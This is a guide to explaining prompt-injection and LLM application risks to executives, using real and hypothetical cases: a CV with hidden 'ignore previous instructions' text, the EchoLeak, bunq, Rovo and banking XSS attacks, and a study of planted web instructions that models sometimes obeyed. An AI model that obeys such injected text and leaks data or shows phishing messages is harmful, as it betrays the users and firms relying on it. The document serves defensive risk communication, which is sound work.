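# Explaining AI security risks to product managers and executives

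## What can go wrong in an LLM application, and who has to decide about it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, and it can then summarise a document, answer a question or draft a letter. An LLM application is a product that passes text to such a model and uses what the model returns. A simple application only shows the answer to the user. Others also look up data or take actions, such as sending an email or paying a refund, and the industry usually calls these AI agents.

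A security engineer who finds a weakness in an LLM application can usually explain it, but a product manager or executive has to decide whether to delay the launch, pay for a change or accept the risk. That person may never have heard of the attack. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *AI and cyber security* for such readers in February 2024. The NCSC advises that managers don't need to be technical experts, but should know enough to discuss the risks with key staff.

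### The main risks

Prompt injection is an attack in which text makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. The attack is direct when the attacker types the text into the application, and indirect when the text is in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The damage depends on what the application can do, and ranges from an offensive answer to an unauthorized payment.

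Confidential data can leak without an attacker. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns that staff may paste confidential information into a prompt, and that a tool connected to company documents may expose those documents.

An application can also have more permissions than its task needs, which security specialists call excessive agency. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by agencies from five countries, gives two examples: a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The extra permissions normally do no harm, but they become dangerous when somebody tricks the assistant.

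All of this can happen in a single attack. The *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), includes a case study of EchoLeak, a weakness in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025. An attacker sends the victim an email that contains instructions for Copilot. The victim does not have to click on anything. When the victim later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email while looking for an answer, and the instructions cause it to collect private information from earlier chats and send it to the attacker's servers. Prompt injection made the attack possible, and Copilot's access to earlier chats determined how much information the attacker could obtain.

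The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of the ten most serious risks to LLM applications. In the August 2026 edition, prompt injection comes first, leaks of sensitive information second and excessive agency third, up from sixth. OWASP acknowledged that prompt injection would not make the list if risks were ranked by recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop the attack, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried it, and the count alone cannot show which explanation is correct. An engineer can fairly tell a product manager or executive that specialists rank prompt injection first, but should not call it the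 most common attack.

The case against excessive permissions is stronger. OWASP (2026) tested its experts' ranking of risks against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the list, said the ranking and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency.

### A CV with hidden instructions

The NCSC's own illustration of prompt injection is a system for recruiters. It comes from a blog post of December 2025 by the agency's technical director for platforms research, who publishes without a surname: David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The attack goes like this:

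1. The developer of the system writes an instruction for the model: score whether this CV meets our requirements.
2. A candidate puts hidden text in their CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.
3. The application joins the developer's instruction and the CV into one piece of text, the prompt, and passes it to the model.
4. The model predicts a continuation of the whole text. The candidate's sentence is now as much a part of that text as the developer's, and the likeliest continuation may well be an approval.
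5. The application treats the approval as a verdict on the candidate and puts them forward for interview.

The candidate never had access to the recruiter's system and needed no programming skill. No component broke down. The developer's mistake was to trust the model's answer as if the model kept the instruction separate from the CV.

The Record, a news site, said the CV trick works "at least in theory". It also listed real attacks, in which attackers used prompt injection to uncover the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing search assistant and to steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant.

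### Why the weakness may be permanent

Engineers with a background in web security tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a web page asks for a surname and the program behind it pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. If an attacker types a fragment of a command instead of a surname, the database runs it. As in prompt injection, the system treats text that should be data as an instruction.

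SQL injection, though, has a proper fix in the parameterised query. The developer fixes the command in advance and passes the visitor's text separately as a value, so the database engine can never interpret it as an instruction. Developers were slow to adopt this. David C puts the peak of the attacks around 2010 and describes a decade of compromises before practices improved, but SQL injection is now rare on websites.

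David C argues that no equivalent exists for a language model. A database handles commands and values differently, so a developer can enforce the difference. A model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions over data that resembles them, label the data, or try to detect attacks before they reach the model. Each of these makes an attack harder, but the model still has no built-in separation between instructions and data. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" will miss the endless other ways to word the same request.

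He therefore prefers to compare an LLM to a confused deputy, the security term for a trusted component that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Developers can fix the classical kind, but he calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy".

David C writes in some places that prompt injection "may never" go away in the manner of SQL injection, and in others that nobody can fully mitigate it. The cautious wording is better to repeat to an executive, because the argument rests on how current models work and doesn't prove anything about all future ones. The argument also concerns the model rather than every product that contains one. A developer can still limit what a model can reach after a successful injection, and David C wants most of the design effort to go there.

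The NCSC held to this position in 2026. In May, it and its counterparts in Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand wrote that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of the models inside them and that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. On 20 August, it advised organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards, because attackers can get round them (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). This advice is interim, and the agency is preparing formal guidance to replace it. In its August list, OWASP similarly recommends that developers constrain what the model may do, on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get past its instruction boundary. A year earlier, the security writer Bruce Schneier had written, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison,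 2025).

### What an engineer cannot promise

When a CV exposes a prompt injection weakness, an engineer can honestly promise to block that CV, but often can't honestly promise to fix the weakness itself. An executive who is told "We will fix it" will consider the problem solved, and will feel misled when a reworded version of the same attack succeeds a few months later.

The engineer can reduce the risk, which has two parts, likelihood and impact. Likelihood is how often we expect an attack to succeed in a given period, such as a year, and impact is the harm it does when it succeeds. A mitigation is a change that reduces either one, and the residual risk is what remains after the mitigation. Suppose the recruiter has an employee read every CV that the model approves. Candidates can still hide instructions in their CVs, and the model will still approve some CVs it should not, but most of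 these now waste only a few minutes of staff time. That wasted time is part of the residual risk, as is the occasional bad CV that a tired reader approves.

The risk owner decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This person has the authority to accept a risk or pay to reduce it, and answers for the result. David C wants both risk owners and security teams to know that no product or appliance will solve prompt injection for them. Sometimes the owner should reject the risk. He writes that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for an LLM.

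### Who can decide what

Public agencies agree that an organisation should settle this responsibility in advance. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends that company policies define who owns the risk of an agent, and the NCSC's advice of August 2026 calls for named responsibility for running one. The British government's *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, lists legal teams, compliance officers and leadership among those responsible for security, alongside the technical experts. Firms assign these decisions to different job titles, but a common division is given below. In it, CISO stands for chief information security officer, the head of the security function, and risk appetite means the amount of risk an organisation has said it will take in pursuit of its aims.

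| Party | Can usually decide | Usually has to leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | How to test the product, how serious a finding is, which changes would help | Whether to delay a launch or live with a weakness |
| Product manager | What the product does, which work comes first, small changes to the schedule | Accepting a risk that lands on the whole firm, such as a leak of customer data |
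| Executive in charge of the product | Budget, launch dates, accepting risks within their own business | Risks beyond the limits that the board has set |
| CISO | Security rules, whether a product meets them, when to take a dispute higher; in some firms, whether to block a launch | What the product is worth to the business |
| Board | The risk appetite, and whether management keeps to it | Individual weaknesses, unless one could threaten the company |

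The product manager is often the first person an engineer can reach, and may be able to reorder the developers' work but not have the authority to accept the risk of a data leak on the firm's behalf. If an engineer reports a weakness and gets no reply, the product launches with that weakness, and the firm takes on the risk without anyone deciding to.

### The support assistant

A hypothetical software firm is about to launch a support assistant, an LLM application that answers customers' support tickets. To let it look up the information it needs, the developers have given it access to every customer's records, not only those of the customer who wrote the ticket. Shortly before the launch, a tester submits a ticket that contains an ordinary question and an instruction to fetch another customer's records and include them in the answer. The assistant's reply contains the records.

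David C's rule of thumb for judging the impact of such a flaw is to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools the model can use. If the recruiter's system can only score CVs, the worst outcome is that a candidate gets an interview they didn't deserve. By the same rule, the software firm is about to let anyone who can write a ticket search its entire customer database.

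The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar hypothetical scenario, in which an agent sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. The attacker gets in through a badly vetted scheduling component, then moves on to billing and refunds. They also recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A firm that followed this advice literally would not launch the assistant in its present form. This firm may decide otherwise, but someone with the authority to make that choice should make it knowingly.

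The tester's report reads:

Through prompt injection, an attacker can write instructions in the body of a ticket that make the agent use the customer-lookup tool with any account ID, exposing one customer's data to another.

The sentence is accurate, and another engineer could reproduce the attack from it. A product manager would first have to find out what prompt injection is and that "cross-tenant" means from one customer to another, and then work out alone whether any of it matters for the launch. The likely reply is to ask when the bug will be fixed. The tester could have written this instead:

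> Anyone who can send us a support ticket can make the assistant reply with another customer's records. We can block the wording we tested, but other wordings will probably work as long as the assistant can open every customer's records. Someone has to decide whether to restrict that access before launch or accept the risk of a leak.

This version has the same facts, but it starts with the customers, makes clear that blocking one wording would not fix the problem, and ends with a choice. The product manager cannot weigh the two options yet because they do not know how often a leak would happen, what it would cost the firm, or how long the restriction would take to build. But they can see that the launch is in question and that the decision may not be theirs.

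## Finding out who decides and what they need to hear

The tester at the software firm now has to find out who can decide about the support assistant and what that person needs to hear. Several recent studies examine directors of large companies, who oversee security without being specialists. Others examine the product managers and product owners who set developers' priorities. The two groups weigh very different things, so an explanation that works with one can fail with the other.

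### What boards decide

*Where Are We On Cyber?* (Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse, 2025) describes interviews with 18 leaders of very large organisations in the United Kingdom. Six were executives, four were non-executive directors (board members who oversee the company but do not manage it), five were CISOs and three were consultants. Half of the organisations had 94,000 employees or more.

Eleven of the 18 said that setting the budget was the only cybersecurity decision boards took part in. One CISO's board kept asking whether it was providing enough money. Another CISO had to explain that they needed less money and more challenging questions.

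An engineer who asks such a board for money will probably get an answer about money, and the board may never discuss whether the support assistant should be able to open every customer's records. Opdenbusch and colleagues would like boards to make more concrete decisions, such as which countries the company may store its data in or how long an outage it can tolerate. The software firm's board could similarly decide that an AI product may read only the records of the customer it is serving.

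Four of the interviewees said that non-executive directors know too little about security and keep quiet for fear of embarrassing themselves. One listed words that can make a director lose confidence, including "derivative" and "firewall". Another thought that an executive could get away with a lot in front of such a board and blame the budget afterwards. Only two of these four were non-executive directors, and they were mostly describing other people, so the interviews cannot show how common the fear is. Still, they give an engineer a reason not to assume that directors who stay quiet agree.

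### Why "risk" is not enough of a common language

Boards already deal with credit risk and market risk, and all five CISOs and two of the non-executive directors were confident that everybody could talk about security in terms of risk too. But when the conversation turned to risk appetite, almost nobody could describe a decision that followed from it. The only concrete example came from an executive, who asked whether a company would pay a ransom and whether it should hold Bitcoin to do so. A consultant said that boards do not necessarily understand what a cyber risk would do to them.

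Everyone used the word without agreeing on what it meant in practice. If the tester tells a director that the support assistant is a "high risk", the director still does not know what could happen or whether it is worse than the other high risks on the agenda.

Learmount's *Beyond the Firewall*, a 2026 Cambridge Judge Business School study, reports similar complaints from 23 interviews with CISOs, directors, regulators and other specialists from several regions. He asked them about particular events in their careers, such as a crisis or a board decision, because general questions tend to get vaguer answers. CISOs described their organisation's risk appetite as "implicit, never written down". One said directors nodded at a chart of risks and then asked only whether the company was green or red.

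Some had found ways to make the risk understood. A regional CISO at a logistics company told the board that a ransom demand was equivalent to losing its Asia-Pacific operation for a quarter, and called this the breakthrough. A deputy CISO at a bank said the board understood an eight-hour stoppage of the trading platform once it was priced at £30 million. In a hospital group, the tone changed overnight after an exercise showed that two weeks without pathology services could kill patients.

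These are success stories told from memory, mostly by the people who succeeded. Nobody tested whether the technical version would have done worse with a similar board. The security company ISTARI, which worked with Cambridge on the study, also has a commercial interest in boards taking the subject seriously. Still, the examples share a useful technique, comparing the attack with a loss the listener already worries about. For a bank that was money, for a hospital it was patients, and a manufacturer in the same study worried most about production lines stopping mid-shift.

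### How much detail, and who delivers it

Three of the five CISOs in the British interviews struggled to find the right level of detail. One said that aiming for the middle had led to very specific questions on one occasion and complaints about too much detail on another.

The directors and executives also disagreed with each other. After an incident, one non-executive director wanted to know whether the company had lost data, whether the loss was material and whether anyone had to call the regulator. Another wanted a chart that a board could understand within two minutes, with the actions needed and their cost. An executive who chairs boards said that if anybody is discussing antivirus tools in a board meeting, something has gone wrong. When the interviewers asked a CISO whether a guide to talking to boards would be possible, the CISO said "Not really", because talking to them is a matter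 of trial and error.

In many companies the security specialist is not present when the board discusses security. All 18 interviewees said that risk or audit committees do most of the board's work on security. One CISO did not communicate with the board directly but prepared material for the chief financial officer (CFO), who presented it, answered what he could and brought the remaining questions back. The CISO thought this worked very well, because the CFO removed the technical concepts and put the subject in a wider perspective.

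This account covers one company and gives only the CISO's side. The arrangement also has a weakness, since a specialist who is absent can't correct a misunderstanding. But it suggests a good test for an explanation, which is whether a finance chief could repeat it accurately to somebody else. A finance chief could repeat "Anyone who can send us a support ticket can get another customer's records", but probably not the tester's original sentence about account IDs and the customer-lookup tool.

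Opdenbusch and colleagues warn against generalising from 18 people. They found their first interviewees through the advisory board of a research programme that the NCSC helped to fund, so these leaders may think about security more than most leaders do. The interviews also took place in the first half of 2021, before LLM applications were common. Directors who habitually ask about budgets may do the same with AI, but the interviews cannot confirm this.

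### When the listener cannot check the answer

A board can ask for reports, question the CISO and attend training and still be unable to tell whether the answers are any good. *Inexpert Supervision* (Lowry, Vance and Vance, 2025), a field study in *Management Science*, examined this problem through interviews with 20 directors, five of whom had experience managing cybersecurity, and 18 specialists who work with boards (11 executives and seven consultants).

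They concluded that directors without expertise often do the same things as expert directors but achieve much less oversight. Specialists described directors asking questions such as "How are we doing?" or, after a breach in the news, "Could that happen to us?" These are reasonable questions, but a director also has to recognise a bad answer and follow up. One CISO gave the board a list of questions to ask the CISO. At another company, a director without expertise regularly went through the details with the technology and security chiefs, in meetings that the technology chief described as three to four hours of training for the director.

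One expert said they did not know what to worry about, so they suggested an independent review of the company's security. The company's CISO admitted that without this push, the company would not have had the review and might never have started measuring how mature its security was.

Directors without expertise saw the matter differently:

- All five expert directors, and 12 of the 13 executives and consultants whose views the researchers could classify, said that expertise substantially affects the questions a director asks. Eight of 13 non-expert directors said it does not.
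- Four of the five expert directors and 12 of 16 executives and consultants were concerned that CISOs filter their reports to look better. Most non-expert directors thought this unlikely.

One CISO said a former superior had always told them to show performance to the board in the best possible light. The researchers also surveyed 33 other CISOs, whose median estimate was that 40% of CISOs filter their reports. Only 2% of those invited answered, and they were guessing about their colleagues, so the figure is weak evidence of how common filtering is.

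Lowry and colleagues acknowledge a bias in their interviews, since directors had a reason to say that expertise matters if they had it and that it doesn't if they lacked it. They also collected opinions about oversight and did not test whether companies with expert directors suffer fewer breaches. One exchange is harder to attribute to this bias. A director without expertise, who had invited the company's CISO to join the interview, said they did not see how an expert on the board would help. The CISO disagreed, despite the awkwardness of contradicting the director in person.

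A warning can lose its meaning as it passes from engineers to executives, even when everyone is honest. Suppose the tester reports that the developers have blocked the wording used in the test, but that other wordings will probably work. The product manager shortens this to "we have blocked the attack", and the executive tells a committee that the problem is fixed. Each person leaves out only a few words, and a committee without expertise cannot tell that anything is missing. The engineer should therefore choose in advance the one or two unwelcome facts that must stay in every version.

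### What directors want to hear about AI

In December 2025, IANS, which sells research and advice to security leaders, surveyed directors about the reports they receive from CISOs. Its partners were Artico Search, which recruits security leaders, and The CAP Group, which advises directors. In the survey, 47% of the directors said that reporting on AI-driven risk needs improvement (IANS, *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks*, 2026), and 12% rated it excellent (IANS, *Boards Give CISO Cybersecurity Reporting a Mixed Grade*, 2026).

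Only 17 directors answered, so the 47% is eight people and the 12% is two. One different answer would have moved either figure by about six percentage points. Even if IANS had drawn the 17 at random from all directors, the true share who want better reporting could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to about 70%. These results don't justify an engineer telling a CISO that "half of all boards" want to hear more about AI.

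The question was also broad, because the directors were rating reports on "AI and emerging tech trends", which covers both criminals who use AI and weaknesses in the company's own AI products. A director who wants to hear more about criminals using AI may have no particular interest in a support assistant.

The other answers match the interviews surprisingly well for such a small sample. Fourteen of the 17 directors were satisfied with reports on regulation, but seven wanted a better assessment of what cyber risk means for the business, and nine wanted to hear more about the effect of changing threats. Directors seem to get plenty of information about whether the company follows the rules but less about how an attack would affect the business.

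IANS says security updates last roughly 30 minutes, but doesn't make clear whether that figure comes from the 17 directors or from a separate survey of 663 CISOs in North America. In 35% of companies, the updates go only to a committee. Each update has to cover everything from stolen laptops to suppliers, so a single AI product will get a few minutes at most, and usually none.

### What product managers weigh

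Most findings about an LLM application never reach a board. They go to a product manager who already has features to deliver by a set date. The techniques for securing software are well known. According to *Incorporating Software Security* (Weir, Becker and Blair, 2022), a major reason competent teams still produce insecure software is that product managers give security too little priority and too few resources.

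*Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021) reports what people in financial firms said about how these decisions are made. A technical lead, a product owner or a head of security can decide whether the team carries out a security activity or skips it, depending on the workload and the release date. One such activity is threat modelling, in which a team works out how somebody could attack its product.

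But a close release date can sometimes help security. The same study found that product owners give more attention to a project near its release, and one interviewee had to deal quickly with vulnerabilities at that time. The difference may be that threat modelling takes time and might find nothing, while a known weakness could spoil the launch. If so, the tester is more likely to persuade a product owner by demonstrating a leak than by asking for two more weeks of testing.

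Customers also influence which security work gets done. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025) found that once a product has its basic protections, companies give the highest priority to security features that customers explicitly request and that benefit most of them. But customers rarely request security features and prefer new functions. No customer will have asked the firm to stop the support assistant from sending their records to strangers, because every customer assumes that it won't, so a product manager who ranks work by counting requests will find none for this protection.

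Product teams differ in how much priority they give security. In interviews with German software companies for *The current state of security* (2024), some said that they could neglect security in favour of features when in doubt. Others considered it about as important as functionality, and one called it "a close number two". A company in a regulated field said that no significant change could go live without a penetration test, in which specialists attack the product to find its weaknesses. An engineer should find out how their own company prioritises security before preparing to argue for it.

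The team's leader can help the engineer persuade product managers. Weir and colleagues ran workshops with 88 developers in eight organisations to help teams find security issues and promote them to product managers. The workshops were effective, and comparisons between the organisations suggested that they work best for groups with limited security expertise and when the team's own leader runs them. Eight organisations are too few to settle who should lead, but a product manager may plausibly listen more readily to the person who plans the work with them every week.

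### A warning that lost to the product

Sometimes the product manager understands the weakness and still says no. In June 2024 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published the story of Andrew Harris, a security specialist who worked at Microsoft from 2014 to 2020.

While investigating a 2016 break-in at a technology company, Harris began examining Active Directory Federation Services, a Microsoft product that let employees sign in once to use nearly all of their work programs. After months of research, he found that an attacker who had broken into a company's own servers could copy a key from the product and use it to forge proof of identity. The attacker could then enter the company's cloud accounts as a legitimate user, leaving little trace.

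Harris reported this to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides what weaknesses the company needs to address. The center declined to act. Its staff argued that an attacker would first have to get into the customer's server, and that this was the boundary Microsoft had to defend.

He then went to the product team with a temporary solution, which was to tell customers to switch off the single sign-in. According to Harris, everyone agreed that the weakness was a huge issue and disagreed that Microsoft should move quickly. He recalled these objections from a product manager:

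- A public warning would tell attackers about the weakness.
- Federal employees signed in with smart cards, and without the feature they could not use those cards to reach the cloud.
- The change could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a government contract worth billions of dollars.

Harris said the team also feared losing an advantage over Okta, a competitor whose users had to sign in twice. He remembered the manager saying the choice "was a business decision, not a technical one". Former employees told ProPublica that product managers had little reason to act fast on security because their pay depended on releasing new products and features.

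The security company CyberArk published the weakness in 2017, and Harris raised it again without success. He left in August 2020. The SolarWinds attack became public four months later. Russian hackers had broken into the networks of companies and government agencies, often through an update to SolarWinds software, and then used the weakness Harris had described to steal data from federal agencies. After the attack became public, Microsoft advised customers to switch off the single sign-in.

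Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It replied that protecting customers is always its highest priority, that several reviews had examined the issue, and that its assessment matched the industry consensus. It also said it considers disruption to customers, how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and what other protections are available. A CyberArk researcher gave some support to the point about consensus, recalling that specialists from other companies had been dismissive too. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the attackers had used the technique in only 15% of the 60 cases the company had identified by then, though he acknowledged there were other victims.

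Harris now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft. The product managers did not return calls, so the details of the conversations come from Harris. Three former associates, who spoke anonymously, remembered him complaining about the decision at the time.

If Harris's account is right, a simpler explanation would not have helped much, because the product team had understood him. The temporary solution would have lost the team sales and annoyed its customers, while a break-in would have harmed the customers. Harris gave the same advice to an official at the New York Police Department, who agreed to switch the feature off. The police had no cloud contract to win, and the data at risk was theirs.

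An engineer in this position needs to reach someone who is responsible for the harm as well as the launch. Harris went to more senior managers, but they sent him back to the response center, and he later said there was "no place to go". The objections were still worth hearing, because once he knew about the smart cards, he could at least have asked whether another stopgap would keep them working, or whether Microsoft could warn the customers who didn't use them.

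### A procedure for the engineer

An engineer can do most of the following in a few short conversations before writing anything for the decision maker.

1. Find the risk owner. Ask who could approve a launch with the weakness still there, and who would have to answer for a leak. If these are different people, look for the manager above both of them. If nobody knows, ask the CISO, who can take the question higher.
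2. Learn which goals and limits this person answers for. Goals might include a launch date, a sales target or a promise to a large customer. Limits might include a budget, a contract or a rule from the board. Since many organisations never write down their risk appetite, ask about an earlier case: when did this person last delay a product, and what convinced them?
3. Choose the level of detail. Start with what could happen and the choice they face, and keep the technical evidence ready for questions. Ask somebody who regularly reports to this person what they usually want to know. One CISO in the British study met the chair of the audit committee before each board meeting to go through the details and plan the discussion.

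More detail is not always safer. An executive in the same study warned that some organisations keep asking for more data to avoid making a decision.

In a small firm, the owner may also be the product manager, the finance chief and the board. *Mind the Gap* (Chang, Heller and colleagues, 2025) studied such people in Israel through 21 interviews at businesses with 6 to 100 employees and a survey of 322 decision-makers. What they wanted to protect depended on the business. A restaurant owner relied on staff data, and the head of a survey company feared a server failure because its surveys usually have to close within 24 hours. A software business cared mainly about its code, since it held no customer information that could lead to a lawsuit. Many interviewees also believed that anything in the cloud was backed up and secure. The interviewees were volunteers describing their own practices, so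 they may have made those practices sound better than they were. Asking owners what they believe already protects them is still useful, because a false belief about this can end the conversation early.

At the invented software firm, the risk owner is the executive in charge of the product, as long as the possible loss is within the board's limits. The tester should still speak to the product manager first. The product manager knows why the assistant can access every record, and might otherwise first hear about the problem from their boss.

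The finance chief gets involved if the change needs extra money or if they report to the board on security. The board needs to hear about the assistant only if a leak could exceed its limits or seriously damage the company. The table shows what the tester should prepare for each.

| Audience | What they answer for | What they need to know about the support assistant | What can wait until they ask |
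|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Launch date, features, customer satisfaction | One customer can obtain another's records by writing a ticket. Blocking the tested wording will not solve this. How long would it take to restrict the assistant to the records of the customer who wrote the ticket, and which features would that affect? | How a language model processes text; the full test results |
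| Finance chief | Budget, financial losses, often the report to the board | What a leak could cost and how often one might happen; what the restriction would cost; which of these figures are estimates | The names of the tools; the wording of the attack |
| Board | The limits on risk, and whether management respects them | Whether one weakness could expose the whole customer database; whether that exceeds the board's limits; which executive is responsible and what they have decided | The individual ticket; the choice between technical changes |

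The three versions must agree on the facts, because these people talk to each other. If the product manager hears that a leak is unlikely and the finance chief hears that it is almost certain, neither will trust the tester's next report. For now, the tester can fill in most of the product manager's row with the developers' help, but the finance chief's row needs figures that nobody at the firm has worked out yet.

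## Turning a technical finding into an attack scenario

Before anyone at the software firm can work out what a leak would cost, the tester has to describe it so that everybody imagines the same event. An attack scenario is a short account of who attacks, how they get in, what the application then does and whom it harms. Its five parts follow the order of events. The listener should be able to picture each part, and the engineer should be able to demonstrate it.

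| Part | Can the listener picture it? | Can the engineer show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker and their motive | A kind of person with something to gain, such as a customer who wants a rival's order history | People with this motive have attacked similar products, or would clearly profit. Otherwise, call the attacker a guess |
| The way in | An everyday object, such as a ticket, an email or a payment | A test in which the text arrives this way, using only the access an outsider would have |
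| What the application does | One action that a careless employee could also have taken | A log or recording of the application doing it |
| The loss | What the attacker gets or changes, and whom it belongs to | The data that came out in the test, kept apart from the data that might have |
| Who notices, and when | A customer, a support employee, or nobody | The alerts and logs, which the engineer checks after the test |

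The two tests catch opposite mistakes. The tester's first report, about account IDs and the customer-lookup tool, described something the tester could demonstrate but a product manager couldn't picture. A product manager could easily picture a gang emptying the whole database overnight, but the tester has no evidence of a gang.

The last part matters because an attack that nobody notices can go on for months. Engineers can easily forget it because, for them, the finding is complete once they have extracted the data.

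### A two-cent bank transfer

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a weakness that their security firm, Blue41, found in the assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Told as a scenario, it goes like this:

1. A fraudster wants a bunq customer's login details.
2. The fraudster sends the customer €0.02 and writes instructions for the assistant in the description of the transfer.
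3. The customer opens the app and asks the assistant for their recent transactions. The assistant retrieves the transfer with the others, and the model follows the instructions in it. The customer then reads a message asking them to confirm their identity again.
4. A customer who obeys gives their login details to the fraudster.
5. The customer has little reason for suspicion, because the message appears in the bank's own app and can mention their real transactions. Vissers and Van hamme do not say whether the bank would have noticed.

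Anyone who has typed "pizza" into the description of a bank transfer can picture how the attack starts. Blue41 demonstrated the transfer and the message in a controlled test, but the fraudster and the stolen login in the scenario are inferences from the kind of message it was.

The bank already had prompt injection filters that could catch crude attempts, but the successful injection looked like ordinary transaction data when read on its own. Blue41 and bunq later confirmed that the bank's changes had fixed the weakness.

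The assistant in this scenario only displays text, but a bank's customers trust what they read in its app, so an engineer should not dismiss a weakness just because the assistant can't act. Agents that can send emails or make payments are more dangerous. Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, called a browser assistant that can only summarise "low-risk" in comparison with them.

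Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents, and its case study ends by inviting readers to book a call. bunq appears to have published no account of its own. A month earlier, bunq had said in *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* that its assistant, Finn, handled 97% of customer support interactions, and that "How much did I spend on groceries this month?" was among the most common questions. This supports the step of the scenario in which customers routinely ask about their transactions, but it can't confirm the weakness.

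An engineer can say that researchers made bunq's assistant show a phishing message by sending two cents, and that the bank has fixed the problem, but not that criminals robbed bunq's customers this way.

### A file that sent out company documents

An executive whose product is for employees may find a workplace case more relevant. Atlassian makes Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they write shared documents. Its assistant, Rovo, can search both. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published by the security firm PromptArmor on 5 August 2026, describes an attack on an employee who wants help with their tasks.

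The employee finds a guide to organising tasks online, uploads it to Rovo and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. The guide contains hidden instructions. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to the end of a web address that belongs to the attacker, and opens that address. Web servers record the addresses that visitors request, so the attacker can read the company's data in their server's log. If the employee reopens the chat later, they see sensible suggestions for their tickets and no sign of the leak.

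The last detail is the most useful for an executive because it shows who would notice the attack. PromptArmor also reported that the attack worked after an administrator had switched off Rovo's web search. An executive might otherwise assume that switching it off had solved the problem.

The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, checked the claims and narrowed several of them. The victim still has to give Rovo the file and ask it for something, although PromptArmor called the attack "zero-click". The attacker can get only what the signed-in employee can open, which may be much less than the company has stored. The finding about the web search switch comes from PromptArmor alone.

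The main point has better support, because a second firm, Varonis, independently made Rovo send data to an outside server, using a link that the victim had to click. Atlassian fixed that flaw on 8 July. PromptArmor said it reported its finding on 23 May and received a case number but no word of a fix. The Hacker News could not confirm a fix as of 8 August, so anyone who tells this story should first check whether Atlassian has fixed the flaw PromptArmor reported.

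In an unofficial post on Atlassian's community forum that spring, Valeri Colon had argued that Rovo's permissions and filters gave it a different risk profile from most public examples of prompt injection. The argument was reasonable, but it was based on the product's design, which is weaker evidence than a test, whether someone is trying to show that a product is safe or that it is dangerous.

### Three grades of evidence

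An engineer can make this difference clear by giving every scenario one of three grades:

- Possible in principle: the design seems to allow the attack, but nobody has carried it out.
- Demonstrated by researchers: somebody has made the attack work, on a real product or a realistic copy, without meaning harm.
- Used by criminals: somebody has tried the attack on real targets for gain or to do damage. The engineer should add whether it is known to have worked.

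The bunq and Rovo cases both have the middle grade. The Hacker News noted that neither of the two Rovo reports contains evidence of an attack on a real organisation, but that this doesn't prove no such attack has happened.

Some steps in an attack scenario may have stronger evidence than others. In Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026), researchers made their own bank's assistant include a small program in its answer, and the bank's website ran it in the customer's browser. Their test demonstrated that the program could fetch the user's email address from the bank and send it to an outside server. Emptying the account is only possible in principle, since an attacker would still have to get past the bank's additional identity checks. The bank also forwarded one of the test conversations to a human employee, so the program might have run on the employee's screen as well, a possibility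 the researchers labelled "untested". Labelling a step this way makes the rest of the report easier to trust.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Executives will ask whether anybody really does this. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mainly in an archive from October 2025, and confirmed 15,387 instructions to AI systems on 11,722 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000.

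Only 13 of these were attempts to extract data, and nine of those were aimed only at the model's own hidden instructions. The largest group was meant to make AI systems produce nonsense. Thousands of others came from site owners who wanted to stop AI systems from reusing their content or to find out whether a visitor was a bot.

The researchers then tested whether such texts work by having 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%. Small models that received the page as plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs. In six runs a model pointed out the instruction and then followed it, so an assistant that warns about an attack may still carry it out.

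It would be wrong to tell the software firm that an attack on its support assistant has a 1.6% chance of success, because most of these texts were crude and nobody had adapted them to a particular product the way Blue41 did with bunq. The models only had to summarise a page and had no customer records to look up. The archive also has little content from behind a login, where customer support often takes place. For data theft, the count supports the grade "used" only in the sense that a few people have made simple attempts. The experiment belongs under "demonstrated by researchers".

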